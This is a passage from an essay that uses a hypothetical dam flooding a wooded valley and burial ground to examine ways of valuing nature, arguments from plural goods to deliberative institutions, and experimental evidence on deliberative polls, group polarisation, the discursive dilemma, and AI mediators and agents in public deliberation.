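The official could measure losses in healthy life years instead of money, but this would count only effects on health. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. Health economists often use this measure, and it works well for comparing treatments. To find the weight for an illness, they may ask how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with it. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. But the dam could destroy the wood and the graves without changing anyone's health, and the official would then count the loss as zero.

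Life satisfaction covers more of life. British government guidance from 2021 lets officials measure changes in units of one point on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year, and suggests valuing each unit at about £13,000. If the flood lowered the life satisfaction of each of the 200 descendants by a full point for two years, they would lose 400 units. If cheaper electricity raised that of each of the 10,000 townspeople by 0.05 points over the same period, they would gain 1,000. The result would depend on a change too small for most surveys to detect. The measure also leaves out losses that people get used to or don't notice, and anything owed to the dead.

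A third method is multi-criteria scoring, which the official has already used in weighting the dam designs' scores for power and wood. People choosing such weights may give woodland 40 points out of 100 because woods are important, without knowing whether 2 hectares or 200 are at stake. This repeats the mistake of the bird study. Careful practitioners instead ask people to compare the actual difference between the best and worst designs on each criterion. This improves the weights, but the method still omits any good that nobody listed and requires a trade-off that some descendants will refuse to make.

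Ratings also depend on context. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a cancer that affects the elderly. When people rated the first problem they saw, before seeing the other, the reefs scored higher on average (3.78 to 3.24). When they gave ratings after seeing both, the cancer scored higher (4.26 to 3.62). Before comparing the two, people presumably judged the reef damage serious for an ecological problem and the cancer minor for a medical one.

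The broadest alternative comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. Its 2022 assessment of the values of nature distinguishes instrumental values, intrinsic values and relational values, which concern people's ties to a place and, through it, to one another. It found more than 50 methods of valuing nature and recommended combining them, choosing methods to suit the decision and the people it affects. It also found that fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies reported that anyone had used the results in a decision.

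An official who followed this advice might survey the wood's species, estimate the town's savings in pounds, and ask the 200 descendants to explain in their own words what the burial ground means to them. Their accounts would record the relation between the families and their dead, which the other measures miss or turn into a number. But plural valuation doesn't provide a rule for combining these results, so the official would still have to decide whether to flood the valley.

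## The argument from plural goods to deliberative institutions

Many pluralists would tell an official who has no rule for combining different kinds of value to stop looking for one and get people to argue about the valley together. The argument for this has four premises:

1. There are intrinsic goods that people's choices and the prices they pay do not reveal.
2. No fixed weights settle the conflicts between these goods.
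3. People work out what the goods require in a particular case by exchanging reasons.
4. One person, a body of experts or a calculation cannot do this as well as a group, or has no right to do it for everyone else.

So collective decisions about such goods need deliberative institutions.

### Goods that escape a formula but respond to reasons

The first premise doesn't depend on there being any good besides welfare. Even if welfare is the only good, a descendant's refusal to sell the grave doesn't show how far her reasons concern her own life, so an official who needs to know has to ask her for them. But the official could ask by post, so the first premise alone doesn't establish that they need a discussion.

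A suitable definition for the second premise comes from the philosopher David Wiggins, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as calling two values incommensurable if there is "no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations where they meet. This is weaker than saying that nobody can rank a particular pair of options. Someone may be sure that the graves matter more than slightly cheaper electricity, and that they would matter less if the local hospital had no power, without having a formula that covers both cases.

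The argument depends on this weaker claim. If fixed weights existed, the official could calculate the answer, and if no reason favoured one option over another even in the particular case, people would have nothing to work out by talking.

Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, defends this middle position, partly from experience of Ethics Bowl, a student competition in which teams debate practical cases. In months of preparation, Bourke's team never found that a single theory settled a case. They weighed duties, consequences, virtues and prudence against one another, and could still explain their conclusions. Bourke considers this ability a mark of practical reasoning, which people can exercise whether or not the goods have a common measure. This is plausible, but people also give fluent accounts of bad decisions, so being able to give reasons for a choice doesn't show that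 they were good enough to settle it.

### Whether people can reason about ends at all

The third premise conflicts with instrumentalism. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines this as the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that their ends cannot be more or less rational. If instrumentalists are right, an assembly can discuss which dam would produce the most power, but it can't find out whether anyone ought to care about the graves.

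Fehige's own account of desire gives discussion some role. Roughly, something is dear to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please her. A townsman who has never seen the valley might listen to the descendants, picture the graves under water, and discover that he minds. He would have learned something about himself. But if his neighbour pictured the same thing just as vividly and felt nothing, an instrumentalist would not call that indifference irrational. A pluralist who thinks the neighbour is missing something has to explain how discussion could show him that.

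### Four accounts of what deliberation does

One explanation is that the goods are there already and discussion helps people to detect them. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. On one reading, the preferences of these competent judges are evidence of a quality that the pleasures have anyway, and every judge could be wrong by failing to notice it. Mill calls the majority's verdict final when the judges disagree, but he may only have meant that nobody could have better evidence. His judges need experience of both pleasures but don't need to talk to each other.

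A second explanation is that people start with vague ends and make them more definite. Aristotle said that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, and many readers took him to mean that we deliberate only about means. Aurel Kolnai argued in "Deliberation is of Ends" that people deliberate about the ends themselves. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two ideas in Aristotle's phrase. One is a means that causes the end, as a cloak causes warmth. The other is a constituent of the end, whose existence already counts, at least in part, as achieving it. If the descendants move their grandparents' bones with a ceremony, the ceremony is part of respecting the dead, not a cause of respect later. People who agree that they should respect the dead therefore still have to decide what that consists of here.

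Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this process "specification" and distinguishes it from both deducing a verdict from a rule and looking for means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends and rules people start with don't have to cover every conceivable act. For example, the rule "don't disturb graves", taken without exceptions, would stop a woman from moving her mother's remains closer to home. The community could specify it as "don't disturb a grave unless the family agrees and there is a fitting place for the remains".

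*Rational Deliberation of Ends* raises the worry that people might specify an end arbitrarily when other ends bear on the choice, and looks for an answer in Aristotle's account of practical wisdom. A specification can go wrong by losing the point of the original end. An official who specified respect for the dead as photographing each headstone before the flood would be recording the graves without respecting the dead. A specification can also conflict with people's other beliefs. If the descendants happily moved 30 graves for a road in 1970, they need to explain why this case is different. But two communities could specify the same end differently, each consistently with its other beliefs, and neither would have made this kind of error. The method also gives people no way to persuade a townsman who doesn't care about the dead, since he has no such end to specify.

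Charles Taylor's account begins with things people feel but don't yet understand. It relies on what he calls strong evaluation. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer 2018) traces this idea to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires. A descendant who chooses between two paths to the graves because she feels like a change makes a weak evaluation. She makes a strong one when she is tempted by the money and ashamed of the temptation, because she judges the desire itself unworthy by a standard that doesn't depend on how much she wants the money.

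People often can't say at first what the standard is. Suppose the descendant tells a meeting that she would miss walking to the grave. A cousin then says that once the valley is under water, nothing will show that their families ever lived there, and the descendant realises that this is what troubled her. Taylor calls putting this into words "articulation". It can change what she asks for, because a pleasant walk to a new cemetery would address her first complaint but not her second.

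Taylor thinks strong evaluations can be wrong. In a passage Meijer quotes, he says they "track some reality", so people can criticise them for misapprehending it. He came to regret the word "evaluation" because it suggests that people create values by valuing things. His main evidence for this reality is that people can't understand themselves or decide how to live without strong evaluation. That shows how hard it would be to give up, but people might be unable to give up a belief even if it were false. Strong evaluations also aren't always admirable. Owen Flanagan objected that someone convinced of the superiority of her own social class would qualify as a strong evaluator, and Meijer accepts that Taylor's broad definition implies this.

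An articulation is also hard to check, because the words can change the feeling they are supposed to describe. An eloquent cousin could talk the descendant into a grievance she never had. In *Sources of the Self*, Taylor suggests comparing the two positions and asking whether moving from one to the other clears up a confusion or makes a person acknowledge something she had been avoiding. This is sensible advice, but a gripping false story can produce the same feeling. In *Moral Articulacy*, Scripter (2013) complains that Taylor relied on "articulation" throughout his work without ever explaining it properly.

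On the most radical account, people make values by agreeing on them. Some readers attribute this view to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in a free discussion. On a constructivist reading, the agreement makes the norm valid. A group could then be mistaken only if its procedure was faulty, for example because participants lied to one another, made threats or excluded the descendants.

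This account suits rules that people have to live by together better than it suits the wood. It implies that if everybody freely agreed that the wood was worthless, it would be worthless, and its defender could not say that they had overlooked anything. It also makes the discussion hard to understand, because someone who speaks up for the wood has to give a reason for valuing it, and "we are about to agree that it is valuable" isn't one. Habermas distinguished norms of justice, which everyone must be able to accept, from a community's values, so he is a poor authority for the claim that assemblies create intrinsic goods. A group can more plausibly create a shared decision. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that the collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to represent it. That may be right, but a decision that belongs to the public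 can still be a bad one.

Some well-known remarks about discussion don't fit neatly into one of these accounts. Sen liked to quote the Chicago economist Frank Knight, who wrote that values are "established or validated and recognized through discussion". Knight's wording covers both creating values and recognising values that already exist. Sen's example is the fall in birth rates in the more literate Indian states, which he attributed partly to public discussion of how frequent childbearing harmed young women's lives. The fall would look the same whether the discussion changed what families valued or made them aware that large families harmed something they already valued.

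The American philosopher John Dewey treated ends more like hypotheses. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic story about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. Nobody could sensibly judge how good the pork was without considering the houses lost to get it. For Dewey, people find out whether an end is worth having by looking at what it takes to achieve it and how they live with the result. An end is mistaken if it fails to solve the problem that led them to adopt it. This is a good way to choose a library's opening hours, because the town can change them next year. It helps less with the valley, because the town can't undo the flooding of an ancient wood.

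The official doesn't have to choose one account for every good. Animals suffer whether or not anyone discusses it, so people can detect that loss. People may have to specify what respect for the dead requires, and articulate what the valley means to them. But the defender of the wood needs an account that allows everyone to agree and still be wrong, which rules out the view that people make values by agreeing on them.

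### When the reasons run out

If Isaiah Berlin was right that reasoned choice between conflicting goods is sometimes impossible, and the valley is such a case, a year of discussion will not produce an answer. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal", Berlin recommended compromises and priorities that are never final. Discussion would still be useful for finding out what would be lost under each compromise.

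The political philosopher John Gray drew a harsher conclusion. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that people with different ways of life should look for a *modus vivendi*, terms for living together in peace, instead of trying to agree on the best way to live. He might advise the town and the descendants to bargain over a lower dam that leaves the burial ground dry. Neither side would need to understand what the other valued. An assembly that asked them to justify to each other their deepest commitments might make a settlement harder to reach.

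Gray is right that peace sometimes matters more than understanding. But peace is also a good, and somebody with less power than the other side may reasonably prefer a quarrel to a quiet defeat. Bourke argues that Gray's own politics also relies on priorities, although Gray had criticised liberals for relying on them. Reasons can rule out bad options even when they don't identify a single best one. In the earlier comparison of designs, no admissible weight made design C the best, though weights alone could not settle the choice between A+ and B. An assembly could reject C by discussion and then vote, bargain or toss a coin to choose between the other two. So Berlin and Gray have a good objection to the claim that deliberation will always find an answer, but the third premise can be kept if "partly" is added to it.

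### Whether a group works it out better

The fourth premise combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about legitimacy. Neither implies the other. For example, an official could know best and still have no right to decide.

Dewey gave a reason to doubt the official's knowledge. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person wearing the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea in "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006), using Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry in South Asia. Men ran many of the groups that set the rules for forest use, while women collected most of the firewood and knew things that the men did not. By excluding women, these groups lost information they needed.

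This objection is strong against an official who never leaves her office, but weaker against one who visits the valley, listens to everybody and then decides alone. She would have the same information, and she might weigh it better than a tired committee. Defenders of deliberation need to show that people do better by answering one another than by each talking to her. The descendant at the meeting is an example, since she understood her own objection only when her cousin spoke, whereas a survey would have recorded that she liked the walk.

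Private reflection can achieve some of what deliberation with others does. A careful person can change her mind by imagining what others would say, but only within the limits of her imagination. Richardson, in *Practical reasoning about final ends*, first argues that a person can determine her own ends rationally and only then explores how several people might do so together. The order matters because the idea of specifying an end does not require other people. Taylor's account gives a better reason to involve them, since people understand themselves in words from a shared language, but a person could also learn those words from a novel.

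Discussion can also make things worse, because an assembly gives an advantage to anyone who speaks well. Scripter quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that conscience need not take the form of words and suspected that those who insist on tidying it up may be the muddled ones. A descendant who can't explain why the grave matters may stay silent while a confident engineer argues that it doesn't, and the others may take her silence for agreement.

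Markets have an advantage here because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out, prices bring together a great deal of knowledge that no planner has, including things people know how to do but couldn't explain. A farmer can sell his field without explaining his reasons. But prices reflect this knowledge only for things people can buy and sell, and what people pay also depends on what they can afford.

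Voting is quick and doesn't reward eloquence. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. A majority of 11 voters will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If people only have to detect a value, a silent ballot might therefore be enough. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Voters who have never heard of the burial ground may share the same mistake. Discussion could correct it, though it could also spread a mistake by leading people to copy the first speaker. Voters also need somebody to write the question, and the ballot can't include an option that nobody has thought of yet,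 such as a lower dam.

Revel and Pénigaud make a similar point about opinion polls, which collect quick answers to questions a pollster has already chosen. A deliberative poll lets participants learn and talk before they answer, but usually still offers fixed options. Newer systems use language models to summarise what people write in their own words, so the objection to calculation can't be that computers only handle numbers. Revel and Pénigaud think these summaries could help a public understand itself, but warn against treating them as binding decisions, because a system's designers influence what it reports.

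Courts already involve an exchange of reasons, since lawyers answer each other and judges usually explain their decisions. In court, 200 descendants with a good legal claim can defeat 10,000 neighbours. Courts are less useful when the law doesn't recognise the loss, as the Sierra Club found when it sued over Mineral King. Judges can tell the official whether she is legally allowed to flood the valley, but that is a narrower question than whether flooding it would be good.

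### The welfarist's assembly

A welfarist can accept almost all of this and hold an assembly for the same reason that a doctor asks a patient where it hurts. On her view, deliberation provides better information about welfare, so an assembly's success would not be evidence that anything other than welfare is good in itself.

This reply is correct but incomplete. The argument for deliberative institutions doesn't count against welfarism, because a welfarist may accept its conclusion. But welfarists and pluralists differ in how they use what people say in deliberation. If a descendant argues that the living owe the dead an undisturbed grave, a welfarist can record how strongly the descendant feels, but can't count the argument itself as a reason against the dam. A pluralist can, but must first defend the good in question with more than the fact that people raised it in an assembly.

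### Who has the right to decide

Even if the official is the best judge of what to do with the valley, being right about the graves doesn't by itself give her authority over the people who visit them. The philosopher David Estlund imagines people replying to such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The descendants could accept that she is wiser than they are and still object that nobody consulted them.

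That objection doesn't depend on plural goods. The town of 10,000 hedonists, who disagree only in their forecasts, would still need one decision, since they can't both build the dam and leave the valley as it is, and each could ask why someone else's forecast should prevail. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this combination, the need for a common decision together with disagreement about what it should be, the "circumstances of politics". Disagreement from any source is enough to create the problem, whereas pluralists who happened to agree about the valley would have no dispute over who should decide.

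Robert Talisse, a philosopher who defends deliberative democracy, has criticised Berlin and several later writers for trying to derive political conclusions from pluralism. Berlin thought that because people have to choose between conflicting goods, the freedom to choose is especially important. Talisse objects that this doesn't follow. A dictator could believe everything Berlin said about goods and still make all the choices himself, regretting what was lost each time. The argument for deliberative institutions has the same gap, because an official can accept its first three premises, think hard about the reasons and still exclude everyone else from the deliberation.

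Pluralists can't easily close the gap by adding that people's freedom or equality matters more than the goods a dictator might secure. If freedom is one of many goods and no good takes general priority over the others, a pluralist can't assume that freedom comes first in politics. Bourke calls this the "priority problem". He tries to avoid it by appealing to facts about value, to limits on what anyone can know and to fair procedures, and concludes that pluralists should support basic rights and a deliberative form of democracy. The appeal to limits on knowledge is the safer part of this strategy, because an official who wants to make the right decision about the valley has reason to hear objections even if she doesn't care about democracy. Fair procedure is harder to defend in this way, since somebody who values speed or expertise can ask why fairness should take priority.

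Pluralism could even count against an assembly that debates intrinsic goods. Weinstock notes that a society may contain very different moralities that are all permissible, and that this might justify keeping particular ideas of the good life out of public policy. On that view, citizens could discuss the cost of electricity and the descendants' rights, but not whether the wood is good in itself. They would avoid imposing a controversial ideal on anyone, but their decision would ignore any value the wood has in itself, which was its defender's original complaint.

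The claim about legitimacy doesn't by itself support deliberation either, because a vote without discussion or a lottery also treats people as equals. Justifying deliberation requires a further principle, such as Joshua Cohen's idea that people who make binding decisions for one another owe each other reasons they could accept. This principle is attractive and applies to hedonists and pluralists alike, but it concerns only what people owe one another. The wood can't vote, object or demand an explanation, so a decision could be legitimate and still ignore its value.

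### What each version of the argument needs

With these repairs, the premises support two separate arguments. In the first, some goods aren't reflected in choices or prices, no formula settles conflicts between them, and people can partly work out what to do by giving reasons. Different people know different parts of what matters, and a deliberative institution finds and corrects more mistakes than the available alternatives. An official who wants to decide well, and has the time, should therefore use one. This argument is valid, but its comparison with the alternatives is an empirical claim that pluralism can't establish. The argument also supports only consultation, since the assembly could find the best reasons and leave the decision to the official.

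The other argument starts from disagreement. People need a common decision, but nobody has a natural right to make it for the rest, and those who impose a decision owe the others reasons and a chance to answer. So the decision should come from an institution in which people can exchange reasons and then probably vote. This argument is also valid, and such an institution gives the participants a share in the decision. But the argument rests on a moral principle about what people owe each other, and it would be just as strong if welfare were the only intrinsic good.

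Pluralism does affect what participants should do in the meeting. Forecasts would be enough if the only question were how much welfare each design would produce, but if there are several goods without fixed weights, participants also need to explain what each good is, what it requires in this valley and what would be lost. Taylor's account gives the strongest reason to talk before anyone draws up the options, because a good that nobody has put into words can't appear on the official's list. But none of the accounts guarantees that talking will bring such a good out. Even an assembly that fully understood why the graves matter could vote to flood them, since the valley has 10,000 townspeople and only 200 descendants.

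## What experiments show about deliberation

Suppose the official holds an assembly on the valley, and support for the dam falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The participants may have realised that the graves matter for a reason they had overlooked, learned that the river often runs low, or copied a confident speaker. The fall in support fits all three explanations, so anyone who thinks deliberation helps people work out what is good has to predict something more specific. Participants should be able to name considerations they had missed. They should also give better reasons than before, and either agree more or better understand what divides them.

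A researcher could test the first prediction by asking people to list everything that counts for and against the dam, before and after the assembly, and comparing their lists with those of people who read the same information at home. An existing measure, the argument repertoire, counts the distinct reasons a person can give for each side. But most of the best-known experiments measured opinions instead, and the newer ones also measured satisfaction and the quality of what people said.

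### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. Organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a few days, and survey them again. Between the surveys, they read balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree. They don't have to reach a joint decision, and they fill in the final questionnaire in private.

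*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered almost the same questions. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of them, Republicans and Democrats started far apart, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

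*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. Stanford University (2021) reported 19, and Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* claims all 26. Republicans moved by as much as 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration questions, as did Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

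Fishkin and his co-authors also combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and repeated the survey in July 2020.

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
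| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had gone by then, and the rest seems to disappear when the participants are compared with the control group. The participants still differed from the control group in how they meant to vote and how they voted in 2020, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to a lasting increase in political engagement. Persuasion's essay reports similar depolarisation in later projects on climate change and democratic reform, and a similar effect on voting after the climate project.

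Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to earlier views doesn't matter for a public consultation, because the organisers want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. An official could accept that, but the return is harder to reconcile with the idea that participants had discovered something, since a person who has come to see why the graves matter should still see it the following summer. She might, however, have forgotten the reasons or heard better ones, and these voters had gone home to a bitter election campaign that may have influenced them.

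The scores also don't show why people's attitudes changed. Stanford University reports that attitudes shifted as participants learned how a proposed policy would affect others personally. If so, they were learning about other people's welfare, as a welfarist would hope they would in an assembly.

A deliberative poll can also leave the overall result almost unchanged. In 2017 a South Korean panel of 471 citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among those who took a side, the share in favour was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after the panel had studied the issue, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day meeting. But by the organising committee's count, the undecided fell from about 36 per cent of the panel at the start to only about 3 per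 cent at the end. An official who looked only at the balance between the two sides would have missed that many people had made up their minds.

Researchers disagree about how much of deliberation's effect comes from talking. Fishkin and colleagues say that when organisers of deliberative polls separated information from discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found nearly the opposite in research on citizens' juries, one of which considered a road through the Queensland rainforest. Jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion, though they may have rehearsed the arguments in advance because they knew a discussion was coming. If private reflection causes most of the change, that strengthens the case for having a wise official read everything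 and decide alone, rather than convening an assembly.

### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

People can also remain divided but disagree in a more orderly way. Suppose three residents rank a high dam, a low dam that leaves the burial ground dry, and no dam.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | High dam | Low dam | No dam |
| Shopkeeper | Low dam | No dam | High dam |
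| Farmer | No dam | High dam | Low dam |

Two of the three residents prefer the high dam to the low one, two prefer the low dam to none, and two prefer no dam to the high one. Whatever the official chooses, a majority would prefer something else. The cycle arises because the farmer ranks the low dam last, perhaps because it would spoil the valley for little power. If she swapped her last two choices, the options could be placed on a line from high dam to no dam, with each resident liking an option less the further it was from their favourite. The low dam would then beat both alternatives. Preferences that fit such a line are called single-peaked, and Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that majority voting among an odd number of people with such preferences can't produce a cycle.

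In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from several deliberative polls to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to this pattern. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, and found that it rose after deliberation. The rise was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants didn't generally come to agree more about which option was best.

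This is probably the best evidence that people can learn what they disagree about without resolving the disagreement. But a group's preferences would also fit a single line better if its members had stopped thinking about one of the issues. If a town came to see the dam purely as a choice between cheap power and respect for the dead, its preferences would fit a line better than if it also cared about the wood, and nobody could tell from the rankings that people had stopped considering the wood.

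### Pricing nature after a discussion

Several researchers have added discussion to pricing surveys. Douglas Macmillan and colleagues compared interviews about protecting wild geese in Scotland with small groups that met twice, a week apart, so that people could ask questions and talk to their families before naming a sum. People in the groups offered considerably less than those interviewed. The lower figure could mean that they thought harder about what they could afford, or that they cared less about geese once they knew more.

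Jasper Kenter and colleagues got a very different result in the Solomon Islands, where they asked villagers to choose between packages of benefits from tropical forest at various costs. At first the villagers made trade-offs that implied a large willingness to pay. After group exercises about the forest and what they valued in it, they refused to give up the most important benefits at any price on offer. An economist could say that the discussion had ruined the measurement, while Elizabeth Anderson or Joseph Raz could say that the villagers had realised the question was wrong. The refusals alone aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right, because a group can also talk its members into a show of loyalty.

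Judy Clark, Jacquelin Burgess and Carolyn Harrison held group discussions with people who had answered a pricing survey about a wildlife scheme on the Pevensey Levels, a marsh in southern England, and asked them what their answers had meant. People said they had struggled to put a figure on the scheme, and some thought that nature's worth couldn't be expressed in money. They wanted a process in which local people could talk to scientists and officials. Asking for reasons comes closer to testing for missed considerations than asking for a second price would, but it doesn't show that people had those reasons in mind when they answered the survey.

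### Who is in the room and who speaks

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put 63 people in Colorado into ten discussion groups. Five groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The researchers screened people to make sure they fitted their city's reputation. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterwards, the people from Boulder were more liberal on all three issues than before, and the people from Colorado Springs were more conservative. Opinions within the groups had also become more alike.

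So people can agree more after a discussion because they have heard mainly one side. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments people think of support the same view, and those who want the others' approval have a reason to move towards it. If the official held one meeting in the town and another for the descendants, she might well get two confident and opposite verdicts. Organisers of deliberative polls try to prevent this with randomly assigned groups, moderators and balanced briefing papers. The Colorado experimenters also asked their groups to look for a consensus, which organisers of deliberative polls don't do.

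However, random selection would leave most groups without a descendant. The 200 descendants make up about 2 per cent of the 10,200 people, so if the official drew random groups of 13, the average size in Dallas, about 77 per cent of them would include no descendants. She would have to deliberately place descendants in groups for most participants to hear why the graves matter from someone who visits them.

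Including people in a deliberation doesn't guarantee that they will be heard. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker studied 94 five-person groups that had to agree on a principle for distributing income. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke for much less than their share of the time. When the group had to decide unanimously, the gap largely disappeared. The voting rule therefore affected whose considerations the group heard during discussion.

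### When the reasons contradict the verdict

Even a well-informed assembly in which everyone speaks can reach inconsistent conclusions. Suppose three members agree that they should reject the dam if and only if the wood is good in itself and the town could get affordable power another way, and then vote on each question.

| Member | Is the wood good in itself? | Is there another source of power? | Reject the dam? |
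|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carys | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for rejecting the dam, and a majority also approves the dam. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The official could follow the votes on the reasons and reject the dam, against the wishes of two out of three members. Or she could follow the vote on the dam, but then she couldn't justify the decision to the descendants, because the assembly has accepted both reasons against building it.

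In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. On connected questions like these, any procedure will sometimes produce an inconsistent or incomplete result if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, gives everyone equal influence and treats every question in the same way. Discussion can remove the conflict in a particular case. If Ben convinced Carys that there was no other source of power, the majority's three answers would be consistent. But discussion doesn't ensure that anyone will change their answers in a way that removes the conflict.

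The dilemma should worry people who want an assembly to articulate values more than people who only want a decision. An assembly that records its views on the wood, the graves and the power supply has many more chances to contradict itself than one that votes once, on the dam, and never discovers the problem.

### AI as a mediator

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and some researchers have tried to reproduce part of what they do with language models. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested one such system, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 participants in Britain. In groups of about five, each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined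 the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the leading statements. The participants ranked these, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked revised versions.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by asking one person in each of 75 groups to mediate, with a bonus for statements that the others preferred. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In other groups, agreement on the issues, measured as the gap between the percentages for and against, rose by about eight points. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in one set of participants. Agreement also rose in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the United Kingdom, but it didn't change in 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

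These are good results for finding wording that people can share. They don't show that anyone found a good they had overlooked, because the main outcomes didn't include this. The participants never spoke to one another, and the assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding. In about 60 per cent of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed.

The machine also has a welfare objective of a sort, because it chooses the statement it predicts people will like best. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier version combined predicted approval using different welfare functions, including a utilitarian one and one based only on the most dissatisfied person. The later version uses rankings, partly because people could gain influence under the earlier method by exaggerating how strongly they felt. Under either method,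 a statement about the valley could win by leaving out the graves if mentioning them annoyed more people than it pleased. The round of criticism gives minorities some protection. They made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and the revised statements gave their opinions a weight of about 36 per cent.

A later experiment used AI to prepare people for a group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

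The researchers scored each discussion on an established index of quality, which covers how well people justify their claims, how they treat counterarguments and whether they look for agreement. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62 per cent of them scored above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start, and one-sided groups gained nothing.

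Opinions changed by almost the same total amount in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. So the quality of people's reasons improved without any extra change of opinion, and a study that measured only opinions would have found no effect. The same language model acted as the chatbot and graded the discussions, so people may have picked up a way of talking that it grades highly. Li and colleagues did check its grades against a second model and against human judgements of 108 messages.

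After the chatbot session, those who took part also reported a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons than the other participants did, but the difference was no longer significant after the group discussion. This self-reported measure is the closest any of these AI experiments came to measuring whether people had discovered a new consideration.

The clearest example of public discussion adding considerations comes from Tessler and colleagues' case history of the American system for allocating kidneys. The system once relied on time spent waiting and expected extra years of life. Critics asked whether this was unfair to old people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After years of consultation with patients, doctors and the public, a new formula weighed ten variables. The process took 20 years. Without a comparison, nobody can say how many of the ten variables a panel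 of experts would have found alone.

### Artificial participants

A mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some researchers have therefore built agents that deliberate in people's place. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget between priorities for AI safety. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. Even in the first case, the other speakers were all AIs, so the experiment didn't compare agents with a discussion among people.

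Unequal influence reappeared in nearly 6,000 further discussions between agents alone. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its client's wishes if the client told it to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Telling it to argue more analytically had no significant effect. One human participant complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

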